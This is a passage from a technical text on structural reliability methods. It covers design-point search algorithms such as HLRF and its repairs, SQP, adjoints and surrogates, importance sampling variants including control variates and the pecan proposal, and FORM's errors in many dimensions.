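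In the running example βκ is −0.106, so the error should shrink almost tenfold per step near the end. As predicted, the distance to u\* falls from 0.0095 after the fourth step to 0.0010 after the fifth.

A strict local minimum has βκ above −1, so HLRF has trouble converging when βκ exceeds 1, which means that the boundary bends away from the origin with a radius of curvature smaller than β. For example, g = 4 + 0.25u₁² − u₂ has its design point at (0, 4), with κ = 0.5 and βκ = 2, so a small sideways error doubles and changes sign at every step. The error stops growing once the search alternates between (1.63, 2.00) and (−1.63, 2.00). Both points are safe, with g = 2.67, and the algorithm never reaches the boundary. A start at the origin finds the design point in one step, but only because the problem is symmetric.

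Even when HLRF converges, it can be very slow. Artin and Salimzadeh, in *A Conjugate Gradient Direction-Based Method to Evaluate Reliability Analysis Problems*, tested it on two normal inputs with a failure region shaped like an ellipse, at β = 8.40. HLRF needed 163 iterations because the curvature at the design point gives βκ = 0.98, so each step lands on the opposite side of that point with 98% of the previous error. Their method, which damps this alternation by blending each new gradient with earlier ones, needed 25. However, it stops as soon as g is zero, which is true everywhere on the failure boundary. Its final point is about 0.009 from the exact solution, compared with about 0.004 for HLRF.

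### Shorter steps and merit functions

The simplest repair is to move only part of the way. Let d be the HLRF step, from the current point to the point that the formula proposes, and set

u_new = u + td, with 0 < t ≤ 1

The sideways error is now multiplied by 1 − t(1 + βκ). Half steps change the factor in the cycling example from −2 to −0.5, so the search converges. But they only halve the remaining gap to the boundary each time, so full steps are better on an easy problem. The algorithm therefore needs a rule for choosing t.

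Such rules usually rely on a *merit function*, a single number that measures progress towards both the boundary and the origin. Zhang and Der Kiureghian, in *Two Improved Algorithms for Reliability Analysis*, use

m(u) = ½‖u‖² + c|g(u)|

where c is a positive weight. Their algorithm, often called improved HLRF, tries the full step first and shortens it until m falls by at least a set fraction of what its slope predicts. This test is the Armijo rule.

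The weight must satisfy c > ‖u‖/‖∇g‖. Otherwise the search could lower m by stopping short of the boundary, since the saving in distance would outweigh the penalty for a nonzero g. With c large enough, the HLRF direction always points downhill on m. The slope of m along d is

−[‖u‖² − (u·∇g)²/‖∇g‖²] − |g| [c + sign(g)(u·∇g)/‖∇g‖²]

The first bracket is never negative, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the condition on c makes the second positive. The slope is zero only if g = 0 and u is parallel to ∇g, which are the conditions for a candidate design point. With a suitable line search, the algorithm is therefore *globally convergent* for differentiable g, meaning that it converges even from distant starting points, though the limit may be only a local solution.

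Shortening the steps can also slow a search that would converge without it. In the running example, with c at twice its minimum, the full second step would raise m from 13.4 to 22.8. Half the step would still raise it, to 14.3, and only a quarter would lower it, to 12.9. HLRF took the full step and reached the design point three steps later.

An earlier merit function by Liu and Der Kiureghian contained the gradient of g, so every trial step needed a new gradient. Santos and colleagues point out that it can also have minima that do not solve the original problem, and that the HLRF direction does not always lead downhill on it. They object to the absolute value in the later function because it creates a kink at the boundary, and they replace c|g| with ½cg². This removes the kink, but for any fixed c the minimum then lies slightly short of the boundary, so their algorithm increases c as g approaches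 zero.

Some repairs need no merit function. *A robust iterative algorithm for structural reliability analysis* introduces a finite step length that controls convergence without a line search, and shows that HLRF is the limiting case as the step length goes to infinity. Roudak (2022) mentions other repairs that borrow from chaos theory, where researchers had already studied how to stabilise oscillating iterations.

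### Sequential quadratic programming

Shortening the step treats the symptom. *Sequential quadratic programming* (SQP) corrects the step itself by taking curvature into account. At each point it replaces the constraint with its linear approximation, as HLRF does, and the objective with a quadratic approximation of the Lagrangian, ½‖u‖² + λg(u). The Hessian of the Lagrangian is

I + λ∇²g

where I is the identity matrix. At the design point, and in directions along the boundary, its eigenvalues are 1 + βκᵢ, the same factors as in Breitung's formula. HLRF drops the second term and works with I alone. *A FORM based inverse reliability analysis using BFGS formula* attributes the poor efficiency of HLRF-based searches on highly nonlinear problems to this simplification.

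SQP usually estimates the Hessian from changes in the gradient between steps, using the standard BFGS update formula, instead of computing second derivatives. The algorithm must then store and update an n × n matrix. The Abdo–Rackwitz method, designed for problems with many variables, avoids this by keeping the identity matrix as its Hessian estimate, and relies on a line search for stability. *First-order reliability method*, by Moutoussamy and Walter, documents an R function that offers the Abdo–Rackwitz method as the alternative to HLRF.

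### Published comparisons

Zhang and Der Kiureghian compared their improved HLRF with the earlier modified version on two problems. The first has four inputs and a g with many product terms, and HLRF with full steps fails on it. The second is an elastic plate whose stiffness varies randomly from place to place and is described by 20 inputs. The last column below gives the total runs each search would need if it computed every gradient by changing one input at a time.

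| Problem | Algorithm | Steps | Evaluations of g | Gradients | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four inputs, β = 1.35 | Improved | 6 | 17 | 7 | 45 |
| | Modified | 8 | 15 | 15 | 75 |
| Plate, β = 3.27 | Improved | 3 | 8 | 4 | 88 |
| | Modified | 16 | 21 | 21 | 441 |

On the first problem the two algorithms take a similar number of steps, and most of the saving comes from computing fewer gradients. Two problems are a small sample, and the inventors of the better-performing algorithm chose them, but later work supports the same conclusion. On 25 benchmark problems, Santos and colleagues found their own version as efficient as the improved algorithm and more robust than both it and HLRF.

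When HLRF converges, few methods need fewer evaluations of g. Sasaki (2000), in *Improvement of a Non-Linear Optimization Algorithm for Structural Reliability Analyses*, ran six algorithms on one failure mode of a frame with seven lognormal inputs. All six found β = 2.88, but HLRF needed 105 evaluations, SQP 155, an augmented Lagrangian method 516 and a simple penalty method 1,148. A sensible practice is therefore to begin with full steps and shorten them only when progress stalls. Sasaki's proposed algorithm does this by starting a line search only after two successive steps without improvement, and it also needed 105 evaluations on the frame.

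Designers often know the required β and want the design parameter that achieves it. Zhang and Der Kiureghian's second algorithm solves this inverse problem by adjusting the parameter and the point u together. For the plate, a displacement limit of 0.19 cm gives β = 3.27, and the algorithm took five steps to find that a limit of 0.172 cm gives β = 3.0. They could not prove that this version always converges.

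### The cost of a gradient

The number of steps is usually small, so the cost of the search depends mainly on the cost of each gradient. Finite differences change one input at a time by a small amount h:

∂g/∂uᵢ ≈ [g(u + heᵢ) − g(u)] / h

where eᵢ is the unit vector along input i. As Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, notes, each step of the search then takes n + 1 evaluations of g. Sasaki's figures show this directly: 13 gradients with seven inputs account for 13 × 8 = 104 of the 105 evaluations. With 1,000 inputs, ten steps would take about 10,000 runs. The runs for one gradient are independent, so an engineer with enough computers can do them at the same time, but the total amount of computation stays the same.

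An adjoint calculation removes the dependence on n. Suppose the simulation finds a state y, such as all the displacements in a structure, by solving equations R(y, u) = 0, and then computes g from y and u. A small change in one input changes y, and finding that change takes a linear solve. Doing this for every input takes n solves. The adjoint method instead solves one transposed system for a vector a,

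(∂R/∂y)ᵀ a = (∂g/∂y)ᵀ

and then obtains the whole gradient as

∇g = ∂g/∂u − aᵀ ∂R/∂u

The vector a contains the sensitivity of g to a disturbance in each equation, and the last formula converts these values into sensitivities to each input. In a simulation over time, solving for a is the backward run that Tong and colleagues used for their tsunami model.

Reverse-mode automatic differentiation applies the same idea to a computer program. It records the operations of a run and applies the chain rule from the output back to the inputs. The gradient typically takes as much computation as two to five runs, however many inputs there are. The method needs the intermediate results of the run, which can fill a computer's memory in a long simulation, so programs often save only some of them and recompute the rest. A greater obstacle for many engineers is that commercial simulation codes do not provide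 adjoints. Whether a simulator can supply useful gradients at all depends on how it is built.

With cheap gradients, Tong and colleagues can also remove the constraint. They consider events of the form F(u) ≥ z, such as a wave higher than z, and for normal inputs they minimise

½‖u‖² − λF(u)

for a chosen positive λ. Under their assumptions, the design point for a threshold z solves this problem for a suitable λ. An analyst can then use an ordinary unconstrained optimiser, and by increasing λ step by step obtain design points for a series of rarer events. The threshold that belongs to each λ is known only after the optimisation.

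### Searching without gradients

If gradients are unavailable and each run takes hours, a *surrogate*, a quick-to-evaluate formula fitted to the runs made so far, can guide the search. The analyst finds the design point of the surrogate, runs the real model there, refits the surrogate and repeats. A polynomial is the simplest choice. Gaussian process regression, or Kriging, also gives a normal distribution for g at every untested point, so the analyst can see how uncertain each prediction is.

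Bayesian optimisation uses this uncertainty to choose the next run. Song, Cui and colleagues, in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization Algorithms for Estimating Design Points in Structural Reliability*, first calculate π(u), the probability under the surrogate that g(u) lies within a small tolerance of zero. The quantity π(u)/‖u‖ is large for points that are probably on the boundary and also close to the origin. If u₀ is the best point by this measure, the next run goes where

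π(u) × max(1/‖u‖ − π(u₀)/‖u₀‖, 0)

is largest. The formula favours points that would be closer to the origin than the current best if they turned out to lie on the boundary. Evaluating it requires no runs of the real model. For design points more than about 2.5 from the origin, the algorithm approaches through a series of intermediate boundaries, g = b₁, g = b₂ and so on, with falling thresholds.

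Song and colleagues tested the new algorithm on a water supply network with 17 lognormal inputs, where failure means the pressure drops too low. HLRF did not find the design point. Three runs of the new algorithm needed 37, 36 and 53 evaluations of g and agreed on β ≈ 2.91, for which FORM gives a failure probability of 1.8×10⁻³. This is close to the crude Monte Carlo estimate of 2.1×10⁻³, but the comparison does not test the location of the design point.

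The result was less clear-cut for a ten-bar frame with 15 inputs. The algorithm found β ≈ 3.63 with 34 to 47 evaluations, while the reference value was 3.87, a difference that changes the FORM estimate by a factor of 2.6. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to the tolerance around g = 0. Part of it may also come from the reference value, which is based on the highest-density failure point in a large random sample. That point cannot be closer to the origin than the true design point, and with 15 inputs it may well be further away.

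Song and colleagues advise against using their method with more than about 30 inputs. A Gaussian process predicts g at a new point from its distance to the points already tested, and in many dimensions nearly every new point is far from all of them. The method also returns only one design point, which they expect to be the nearest to the origin but have not proved is. A surrogate therefore suits a slow model with a few dozen inputs at most, and an adjoint is the practical choice for thousands of inputs.

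### Functions that break the search

The search uses the value and slope of g to estimate where the boundary lies, so it can fail even when the failure region is simple. For example, for the beam with resistance R, load S and g = R − S, HLRF finds the design point at distance 4 in one step. Replacing g with tanh(g/25) leaves the boundary and β unchanged but compresses all values into the range from −1 to 1. At the origin, the new function is almost flat, with a value of 0.999 and a slope of 0.0013. HLRF divides the value by the slope and jumps to a distance of 745, where the computed slope is zero and the next step would divide by zero.

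If the simulation outputs only whether the system failed, the gradient is zero everywhere except at the failure boundary, where it does not exist. Bisection can still locate the boundary along a given line from the origin, and ten runs narrow the interval about a thousandfold. But the number of directions to try grows rapidly with the number of inputs.

Noise is harder to notice. If each value of g can be wrong by up to ε, a finite difference with step h has an error of up to 2ε/h from the noise, plus about h|g″|/2 from the curvature of g. Reducing h shrinks the second term but increases the first. In the running example, the second derivative in u₁ is −1, so for ε = 0.01 the best step is h = 0.2, and the error can still reach 0.2. With h = 0.001 it could reach 20. The true slope in u₁ at the origin is only 0.1, so even with the best h the error can reverse the sign of the estimated slope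 and send the search down the other side of the parabola.

Jumps in g cause a similar problem. If g drops from 0.3 to −0.2 as a part breaks, it is never zero, and the slope on either side gives no information about where the drop occurs. Gerasimov and Vořechovský (2023), in *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition*, also consider models that return no answer for some inputs. They argue that most methods relying on a smooth g fail completely under such conditions.

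Their alternative uses only the outcome of each run, safe or failed. It divides the explored part of the input space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) whose corners are the points already tested. If all corners of a simplex have the same outcome, the algorithm assigns that outcome to the interior. If the outcomes differ, the boundary between safe and failed inputs must pass through the simplex, and the algorithm may place a new run there. It also tests points outside the explored part, where an unknown failure region could lie. The method works best with no more than eight inputs, and it can miss a small failure region that lies entirely inside a simplex with safe corners.

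Vrouwenvelder points out that an engineer at least notices when a search fails to converge, but may not notice when it converges to a local minimum. Two checks at the reported point require little computation and catch many other errors. The value of g should be tiny compared with its value at the origin, and the angle between −∇g and u should be close to zero. In the ellipse problem of Artin and Salimzadeh, any point on the boundary would pass the first check. Neither check can detect a nearer failure point elsewhere.

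## Importance sampling centred on the design point

FORM and SORM give no indication of their own error. With a few hundred more runs, an analyst can instead estimate the probability from the true g by importance sampling, using a normal proposal with its mean at u\* and the same unit variances as the original inputs.

### The estimator

The proposal density is φₙ(u − u\*), so the weight of a sample is

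φₙ(u)/φₙ(u − u\*) = exp(−½‖u‖² + ½‖u − u\*‖²) = exp(−u\*·u + β²/2)

The analyst draws N points from this proposal and runs the model at each one. The importance sampling estimate is then

p̂ = (1/N) Σ I[g(uₖ) ≤ 0] exp(−u\*·uₖ + β²/2)

For the beam, u\* = (−3.2, 2.4) and β²/2 = 8. A sample at (−3.5, 3.0) has g = −15, so the beam fails, and the weight is exp(−18.4 + 8) = 3.0×10⁻⁵. A sample at (−2.5, 2.0) has g = 20, so the beam survives and the sample contributes zero. On average, the beam fails in half of the samples, compared with about one in 32,000 under crude Monte Carlo.

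The proposal density is positive everywhere, so the estimator is unbiased whatever the shape of the failure region, even if the search stopped at the wrong point, although the variance may then be enormous. The spread of the weighted samples also gives an estimate of the error, which Vořechovský considers a great advantage of importance sampling. This error estimate is reliable only if the samples reach every part of the failure region that contributes substantially to the failure probability. Centring the proposal density on the design point rests on the premise, described by Vořechovský, that most of the failure probability lies in a small neighbourhood of that point.

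Harbitz presented importance sampling for failure probabilities at a conference in Florence in 1983 and returned to the subject in *An efficient sampling method for probability of failure calculation* (1986). Shinozuka's *Basic Analysis of Structural Safety*, also from 1983, recommended Monte Carlo techniques as a practical alternative to other ways of estimating limit-state probabilities. Bourgund and Bucher at the University of Innsbruck developed the version centred on the design point into a procedure called ISPUD, which engineers still use under that name, and published a user's manual in 1986. Ansys' *Importance Sampling Procedure Using the Design Points (ISPUD)* describes software in which FORM finds the design point and sampling can continue until the coefficient of variation falls below a chosen value. A second manual page, Ansys' *Importance Sampling Using the Design Point (ISPUD)*,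 notes that the method can overcome FORM's linearisation error if the search has found the correct point.

Bucher and Macke (2002), in *Time-variant reliability*, applied the same estimator to vibrating systems. The inputs are random disturbances at successive time steps, so the design point is the most likely sequence of disturbances that causes failure. Adding this sequence to the simulation as an extra force pushes each run towards failure, and the weight corrects for the added force. In their example, a lightly damped oscillator fails if it exceeds a threshold within 50 time units. The extra force that makes it fail at the end of that period does little until about time 30, then drives the oscillator at its resonant frequency. Failure can occur at any step, so they computed one design point per step and sampled from a mixture of the resulting proposals. Their estimates from 1,000 samples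 agreed with a million crude Monte Carlo runs for probabilities above 10⁻⁵, below which the crude method became unreliable.

### How many samples a flat boundary needs

The variance depends on the average squared weight of the failures. Write w for the weight and q for the proposal density. Since wq = φₙ, one factor of w turns the proposal back into the original density:

E[w²; failure] = ∫ I[g(u) ≤ 0] w(u) φₙ(u) du

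Completing the square in the exponent gives w(u)φₙ(u) = e^(β²) φₙ(u + u\*), which is a normal density centred on −u\*, the mirror image of the design point. Therefore

E[w²; failure] = e^(β²) × P(−u\* + Z lies in the failure region)

where Z is a standard normal vector. If the failure region is a half-space at distance β from the origin, −u\* is at distance 2β from its boundary. The probability on the right is then Φ(−2β), and

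E[w²; failure] = e^(β²) Φ(−2β)

Subtracting p² gives the variance of one sample. Dividing that by Np², with p = Φ(−β), gives the squared coefficient of variation:

δ² = [e^(β²) Φ(−2β)/Φ(−β)² − 1]/N

The table shows how many samples an error of 10% requires.

| β | Failure probability | Crude Monte Carlo | Sampling at the design point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3×10⁻³ | 74,000 | 340 |
| 4 | 3.2×10⁻⁵ | 3.2 million | 450 |
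| 5 | 2.9×10⁻⁷ | 350 million | 570 |

For large β, the ratio in the formula approaches ½β√(2π), or about 1.25β. The required number of samples therefore grows roughly in proportion to β, while for crude Monte Carlo it grows as 1/p. At β = 30, where p is about 5×10⁻¹⁹⁸, importance sampling needs only 3,700 samples.

Importance sampling needs more samples to resolve a small error in FORM than a large one. In a seven-input example from *Overview of Structural Reliability Analysis Methods* (Huang, El Hami and Radi, 2016), FORM gives β = 3.41 and p = 3.2×10⁻⁴, while SORM and a reference run of 10⁸ crude Monte Carlo samples both give about 3.4×10⁻⁴. Importance sampling at the design point gave an accurate answer with fewer samples than crude Monte Carlo. But FORM's error is only about 5%, and by the half-space formula, measuring p to within 1% takes about 39,000 samples, so the SORM correction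 is the better choice if second derivatives are available.

The linear growth with β comes from a mismatch between the proposal and the ideal proposal, which is the original density restricted to the failure region and divided by p. Renganathan and Booth (2026) point out in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* that every sample from the ideal proposal has a weight of exactly p, so a single sample gives the answer. Nobody can use it directly because it contains p. For a half-space, its density along α starts at the boundary and falls off almost exponentially, with a mean depth of about 1/β.

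Most of the estimate comes from samples in a thin layer just beyond the boundary, because the weight falls by a factor of e for every 1/β of extra depth (0.2 at β = 5 and 0.03 at β = 30). The shifted normal distribution is much wider, extending about one unit to either side of the boundary, so half of its samples are safe and many of the failures lie too deep to contribute much. Only a fraction of the samples, of order 1/β, lands in the layer.

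### The effect of curvature

Li and colleagues proved in October 2026 that the same growth occurs for curved boundaries. They use the limit in which SORM becomes exact, multiplying the variance of the inputs by a factor ε that shrinks towards zero, so β grows as 1/√ε. They found that the coefficient of variation grows as ε^(−1/4), which is the same as √β. Their symbol κ stands for −βκ in the notation used here. After this conversion, their result for large β is

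Nδ² ≈ 1.25β ∏ (1 + βκᵢ)/√(1 + 2βκᵢ)

The product equals 1 for a flat boundary and is greater than 1 for a curved one. A single direction with βκ = 3 multiplies the required number of samples by 1.5, and one with βκ = −0.4 multiplies it by 1.3. As βκ approaches −0.5, the factor grows without limit.

The proof needs two conditions beyond those for SORM. The design point must be the failure point nearest to −u\* as well as to the origin, and 1 + 2βκᵢ must be positive in every direction. Both conditions follow from the formula for the squared weight, which acts as if the samples were centred at −u\*. Geometrically, the failure region must stay outside a ball of radius 2β around −u\*, touching it only at u\*, and the boundary there must bend towards the origin less sharply than the ball does. A failure region that lies entirely beyond the tangent plane at u\* satisfies these conditions. The running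 example does not, because the other arm of its parabola passes within 0.8 of −u\*, so the variance per sample is far higher than for crude Monte Carlo.

Li and colleagues tested the theory on the two-variable system with 4,000 random inputs:

dx = (−x − xy) dt + √ε dB₁

dy = (−4y + x²) dt + ½√ε dB₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are independent Brownian motions, the continuous-time version of a random walk. The system starts at x = y = 0, where it would stay without noise, and fails if x + 2y is at least 3 at time 1. Lowering ε from 10 to 0.01 reduces the failure probability from 0.19 to 5×10⁻²⁰³. As ε fell, crude Monte Carlo with 100,000 simulated paths per estimate soon found almost no failures. The shifted normal proposal worked at every noise level, and its error grew at the predicted rate.

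### SORM as a control variate

A *control variate* is a second quantity, computed from the same samples, whose true mean is known. If its sample average comes out too high by chance, the main estimate is probably too high as well, and the analyst can correct for this. Li and colleagues use what each sample would contribute if the failure boundary were the SORM paraboloid. Let h = α·u − β be the height of a sample above the tangent plane and v its position within the plane. The control variate is

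V = I[h ≥ ½ Σ κᵢvᵢ²] exp(−β²/2 − βh + h²/2)

Without the term h²/2, the exponential would be the ordinary weight. The extra term cancels the normal density of h, which makes the mean easy to calculate:

E[V] = e^(−β²/2)/(β√(2π)) × ∏ (1 + βκᵢ)^(−1/2)

This is Breitung's formula with the large-β approximation of Φ(−β). If V̄ is the sample average of V, the corrected estimate is

p̂ − c(V̄ − E[V])

The analyst estimates the best c from the samples by dividing the covariance of V and the weighted failures by the variance of V. For rare failures the best c is close to 1. With c = 1, the corrected estimate is the SORM value plus the average difference between the true contributions and the paraboloid's, so the samples are needed only to estimate the error of SORM.

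Samples beyond both the real boundary and the paraboloid almost cancel. The remaining variance comes mainly from the narrow gap between the two surfaces, whose width depends on the third derivatives of g. Li and colleagues prove that the coefficient of variation then stays bounded as ε shrinks.

The proof applies to a version that discards samples at extreme heights, because V itself has infinite variance. The factor exp(h²/2) grows too fast for the normal tail to offset once h exceeds 2β. At β = 5, that threshold is ten standard deviations from the centre of the proposal, so no realistic run would produce such a sample.

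### A proposal shaped like the failure region

Li and colleagues also designed a new proposal, which they call *pecan*, for piecewise-exponential, curvature-corrected and anisotropic. It imitates the ideal proposal near the design point. To draw a sample, the analyst takes four steps:

1. Draw each vᵢ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/(1 + βκᵢ). This narrows the proposal in directions where the boundary bends away from the origin and widens it where the boundary bends towards the origin.
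2. Compute the height of the paraboloid at this position, b = ½ Σ κᵢvᵢ².
3. With probability 1 − ω, place the sample above the paraboloid at h = b + E/β, where E is exponential with mean 1. With probability ω, place it a random distance below the paraboloid.
4. Run the model and, if the system fails, weight the sample by the ratio of the original density to the proposal density.

The samples below the paraboloid are necessary because the real failure region may extend there. Other researchers had earlier suggested using only the exponential part, which would have biased the estimate. A large ω wastes samples on a region that is mostly safe, but a small ω gives very large weights to the few failures found there. The best ω shrinks in proportion to √ε.

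With this choice, the coefficient of variation falls as ε^(1/4), so rarer failures need fewer samples. The proof assumes that v stays within a fixed radius of the design point, and the constants in the result may be large. In the two-variable test, the error fell steadily as ε decreased. Combining pecan with a control variate gave the lowest error, though Li and colleagues have not analysed this combination mathematically.

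### A test on nonlinear waves

The Korteweg–de Vries equation describes waves in shallow water. Li and colleagues added damping and random forcing. In the main version of their test, the forcing has 2,000 normal inputs, two for each of 1,000 time steps. The system fails if the wave at a chosen location is higher than 8.39 at the final time. The failure boundary is strongly curved, with βκ about 57 in one direction.

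The table gives the median coefficient of variation over 20 repetitions, each with 10,000 samples. The last column refers to a modified pecan that uses less curvature when the noise is strong.

| Failure probability | Shifted normal | Shifted normal with control variate | Pecan | Modified pecan with control variate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2×10⁻⁷ | 6.6% | 4.9% | 3.8% | 2.3% |
| 3.6×10⁻¹⁸ | 8.3% | 4.6% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
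| 3.3×10⁻¹⁵⁴ | 14.1% | 3.9% | 0.8% | 0.7% |

The results agree well with the theory. In the last row, β is about 26, and the curvature formula, using only the most curved direction, predicts an error of 13% for the shifted normal, close to the measured 14%. The number of samples needed for a given error is proportional to the square of these percentages. At a failure probability of 3.3×10⁻¹⁵⁴, the best method therefore needs about 450 times fewer samples than the shifted normal. At 1.2×10⁻⁷, a more typical value in engineering, it needs only about 9 times fewer. The new methods also require the curvatures at the design point, and in this test Li and colleagues computed 100 of them.

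At a failure probability of 3.5×10⁻⁴, pecan was less accurate than the shifted normal. Its standard deviation in the most curved direction is only 0.13, but the real failure region extends well beyond the area where the paraboloid fits. Few samples reached those parts, and those that did had very large weights. The modified version solves this by multiplying the curvature by 1/(1 + ε²), which widens the proposal at high noise and barely changes it at low noise. The ranking of the methods stayed essentially the same when finer time steps increased the number of inputs from 1,000 to 4,000.

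### How few samples are too few

A coefficient of variation can be misleading when a few very rare samples have huge weights. Li and colleagues therefore also apply a theorem by Chatterjee and Diaconis from 2018, which compares the proposal with the ideal one directly. Let L be the logarithm of the ideal density divided by the proposal density, and let D be the average of L over samples from the ideal proposal. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution matches another. The critical sample size is

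N_c = e^D

For any positive t, the theorem states that

- with N = N_c e^(2t) samples, the average relative error is at most e^(−t/2) + 2P(L > D + t);
- with N = N_c e^(−2t) samples, the probability that the estimate reaches even a fraction ζ of p is at most e^(−t) + P(L ≤ D − t)/ζ.

Both probabilities on the right refer to samples from the ideal proposal. If L rarely falls far below its mean, an estimate from far fewer than N_c samples is probably much too low, because the samples with the largest weights have not yet appeared. The estimator is still unbiased, because the occasional run that includes one of these samples gives a result far above p.

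For crude Monte Carlo, N_c is 1/p, the number of runs expected to produce one failure. For the shifted normal and a flat boundary, it is about 0.92β, or roughly 5 samples at β = 5. The first bound greatly overstates the sample size needed for a given accuracy. Reducing e^(−t/2) to 0.1 takes 10,000 times N_c, or about 50,000 samples here, while the variance calculation gives 570. The theorem is more useful when the variance is infinite or nearly so, since N_c can still be finite. It is hard to apply in practice because D depends on the true failure region. An analyst can calculate N_c from the curvatures at u\*, but this value does not account for any failures elsewhere.

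### Line sampling

*Line sampling* uses only the direction of the design point, α. The analyst draws a random position v in the plane through the origin perpendicular to α, using a standard normal distribution. From there, a search parallel to α finds the distance c at which g reaches zero. If every point beyond that distance fails and every point before it is safe, the failure probability on this line is Φ(−c). Averaging over N lines gives

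p̂ = (1/N) Σ Φ(−cₖ)

The method replaces random sampling along the most important direction with an exact calculation, so the variance per line is never larger than crude Monte Carlo's variance per sample. If the boundary is flat, every line gives c = β, so one line is enough. Each line takes several model runs, because the analyst has to locate the boundary by interpolation or root-finding. An inaccurate α increases the variance but causes no bias, as long as the search finds every point where a line crosses the boundary.

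In the running example, lines that pass the origin at offsets of −1, 0 and 1 meet the boundary at distances c of 2.890, 2.906 and 2.886. The average of Φ(−c) over all lines is 1.95×10⁻³, with a coefficient of variation of only 11% for a single line. This agrees with the SORM estimate, and both are well below the true value of 3.02×10⁻³. Searching each line in both directions would recover the missing probability, because the lines also cross the other arm of the parabola on the opposite side of the origin.

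### Leaving out the safe ball

The ball of radius β around the origin contains no failures, so there is no need to run the model inside it. The analyst can draw from the original distribution restricted to the outside of the ball, by choosing a direction at random and then a distance greater than β from the appropriate distribution. The failure probability is

p = P(‖u‖ ≥ β) × P(failure | ‖u‖ ≥ β)

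The first factor comes from the chi-squared distribution, which describes ‖u‖², and the samples estimate the second. Later authors trace this idea to Harbitz.

With two inputs, the first factor is e^(−β²/2). In the running example this is 0.0147, so about 21% of the samples fail, and 390 samples are enough for a 10% error, compared with 33,000 for crude Monte Carlo. The samples surround the origin, so they reach both arms of the parabola. For the beam, the method needs about 960 samples, roughly twice as many as the shifted normal, because most of them lie in directions that do not lead to failure.

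The advantage shrinks quickly as the number of inputs grows, because a random point is then usually far from the origin. At β = 4, 0.03% of the original distribution lies outside the ball with two inputs, 10% with ten inputs and 72% with twenty. Leaving out the ball reduces the work about tenfold with ten inputs and by less than a third with twenty. Vořechovský also leaves out the region beyond a larger outer radius, where the remaining probability is negligible.

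The same ball can also save model runs when the proposal is a shifted normal, since any sample closer to the origin than β is safe and doesn't need to be run. With two inputs, almost half of the samples fall inside the ball. Both uses of the ball require that the search found the nearest failure point. If it stopped at a local minimum farther out, the ball may contain failures, and the estimate will then be too low however many samples the analyst draws.

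### Adapting the proposal to the samples

Instead of fixing the proposal in advance, an analyst can improve it from the failures found so far. The *cross-entropy method* looks for the normal distribution closest to the ideal proposal, in the sense of the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence. Its mean and covariance matrix are those of the weighted failures:

m = Σ wₖuₖ / Σ wₖ

C = Σ wₖ(uₖ − m)(uₖ − m)ᵀ / Σ wₖ

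where the sums run over the samples that failed. The analyst draws new samples from this distribution, updates m and C, and repeats.

In *Large deviation theory-based adaptive importance sampling for rare events in high dimensions*, Tong and Stadler (2022) identify three difficulties with this method. A good update requires many failure samples, and a poor initial proposal produces too few. With many inputs, even a good proposal needs a large number of samples to estimate the covariance matrix. Analysts also usually discard the samples from the fitting stage when they compute the final probability, which wastes computationally intensive runs.

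Their own method uses the design point to address all three. It first searches for u\*, so the first proposal already produces failures. It then uses the first and second derivatives at u\* to identify the few directions that matter most for the failure probability, and performs the cross-entropy updates only in those directions. It also uses every sampling run in the estimate of p. The method needs derivatives only at the beginning and has no settings that require careful tuning.

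The method assumes that the inputs are normal, or can be transformed to be normal, and that the optimisation problem has a unique solution. The selected directions are not guaranteed to be the best, but a poor selection affects only the efficiency of the estimate. Tong and Stadler could not prove that one variant of the sampler gives an unbiased estimate, although they saw no significant bias in their tests.

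Li and colleagues included this sampler in their two-variable test, restricting the updates to eight directions. Its median coefficient of variation stayed roughly constant as the noise decreased, a better result than the shifted normal gave, but in some repetitions the error was far larger than the median. They explain these large errors with a one-dimensional example in which the ideal proposal falls off almost exponentially beyond the boundary, with a standard deviation of about 1/β. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance falls off much faster in the tail, so the rare samples that land there receive enormous weights. If the fitted variance is at most half of the original, the variance of the estimate is infinite, and a close fit has a variance below this limit even at moderate β. The original shifted normal avoids the problem because it keeps the full variance of the inputs,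 and pecan avoids it because its tail is exponential.

If the model has no usable gradients, an analyst can learn the proposal without a design point. Renganathan and Booth fit a Gaussian process surrogate to the runs made so far and use it to estimate the probability of failure at each untested input. They multiply this probability by the original density to approximate the ideal proposal, and mix in some samples from the original distribution so that the method keeps exploring. Each new run improves both the surrogate and the estimate of p. They aim for accurate results from hundreds of runs rather than the thousands they consider typical, and prove that the proposal converges to the ideal one as the number of runs grows. Because this guarantee holds only in the limit, a few hundred runs can still miss a small failure region.

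## Curved boundaries and many dimensions

Few failure boundaries are exactly flat, so FORM usually has some error. The error is often modest with two inputs but can reach a factor of thousands with many, even if the reliability index β and the curvature in each direction stay the same.

### A sphere and a ball

Suppose a system fails whenever its inputs lie outside a sphere of radius 3 around the origin. The boundary bends towards the origin everywhere. Its distance from the origin is 3, so FORM gives Φ(−3) = 0.00135 for any number of inputs n. The true probability is the chance that ‖u‖² exceeds 9, which comes from the chi-squared distribution. For even n it is

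p = e^(−9/2) [1 + 9/2 + (9/2)²/2! + … + (9/2)^(n/2−1)/(n/2−1)!]

The boundary bends the other way if the system fails inside a ball of radius 1 centred at distance 4 from the origin. The nearest failure point is again at distance 3, so the FORM estimate is the same.

| Inputs | FORM, both cases | Truth, failure outside the sphere | Truth, failure inside the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00135 | 0.011 | 5.9×10⁻⁴ |
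| 4 | 0.00135 | 0.061 | 9.4×10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 0.00135 | 0.53 | 1.1×10⁻⁷ |
| 20 | 0.00135 | 0.98 | 8.2×10⁻¹⁴ |

With ten inputs, FORM's estimate is about 400 times too low for the sphere and about 12,000 times too high for the ball. Each additional input can move a point outside the sphere, but it also adds a coordinate that must be small for the point to be inside the ball.

SORM gives an infinite failure probability for the sphere. The curvature is −1/3 in every direction along the boundary, so 1 + βκ is zero and Breitung's formula divides by zero. The formula works only if the density along the boundary falls off on either side of u\*, but on the sphere the density is constant. Every boundary point is therefore a design point, and none dominates the integral.

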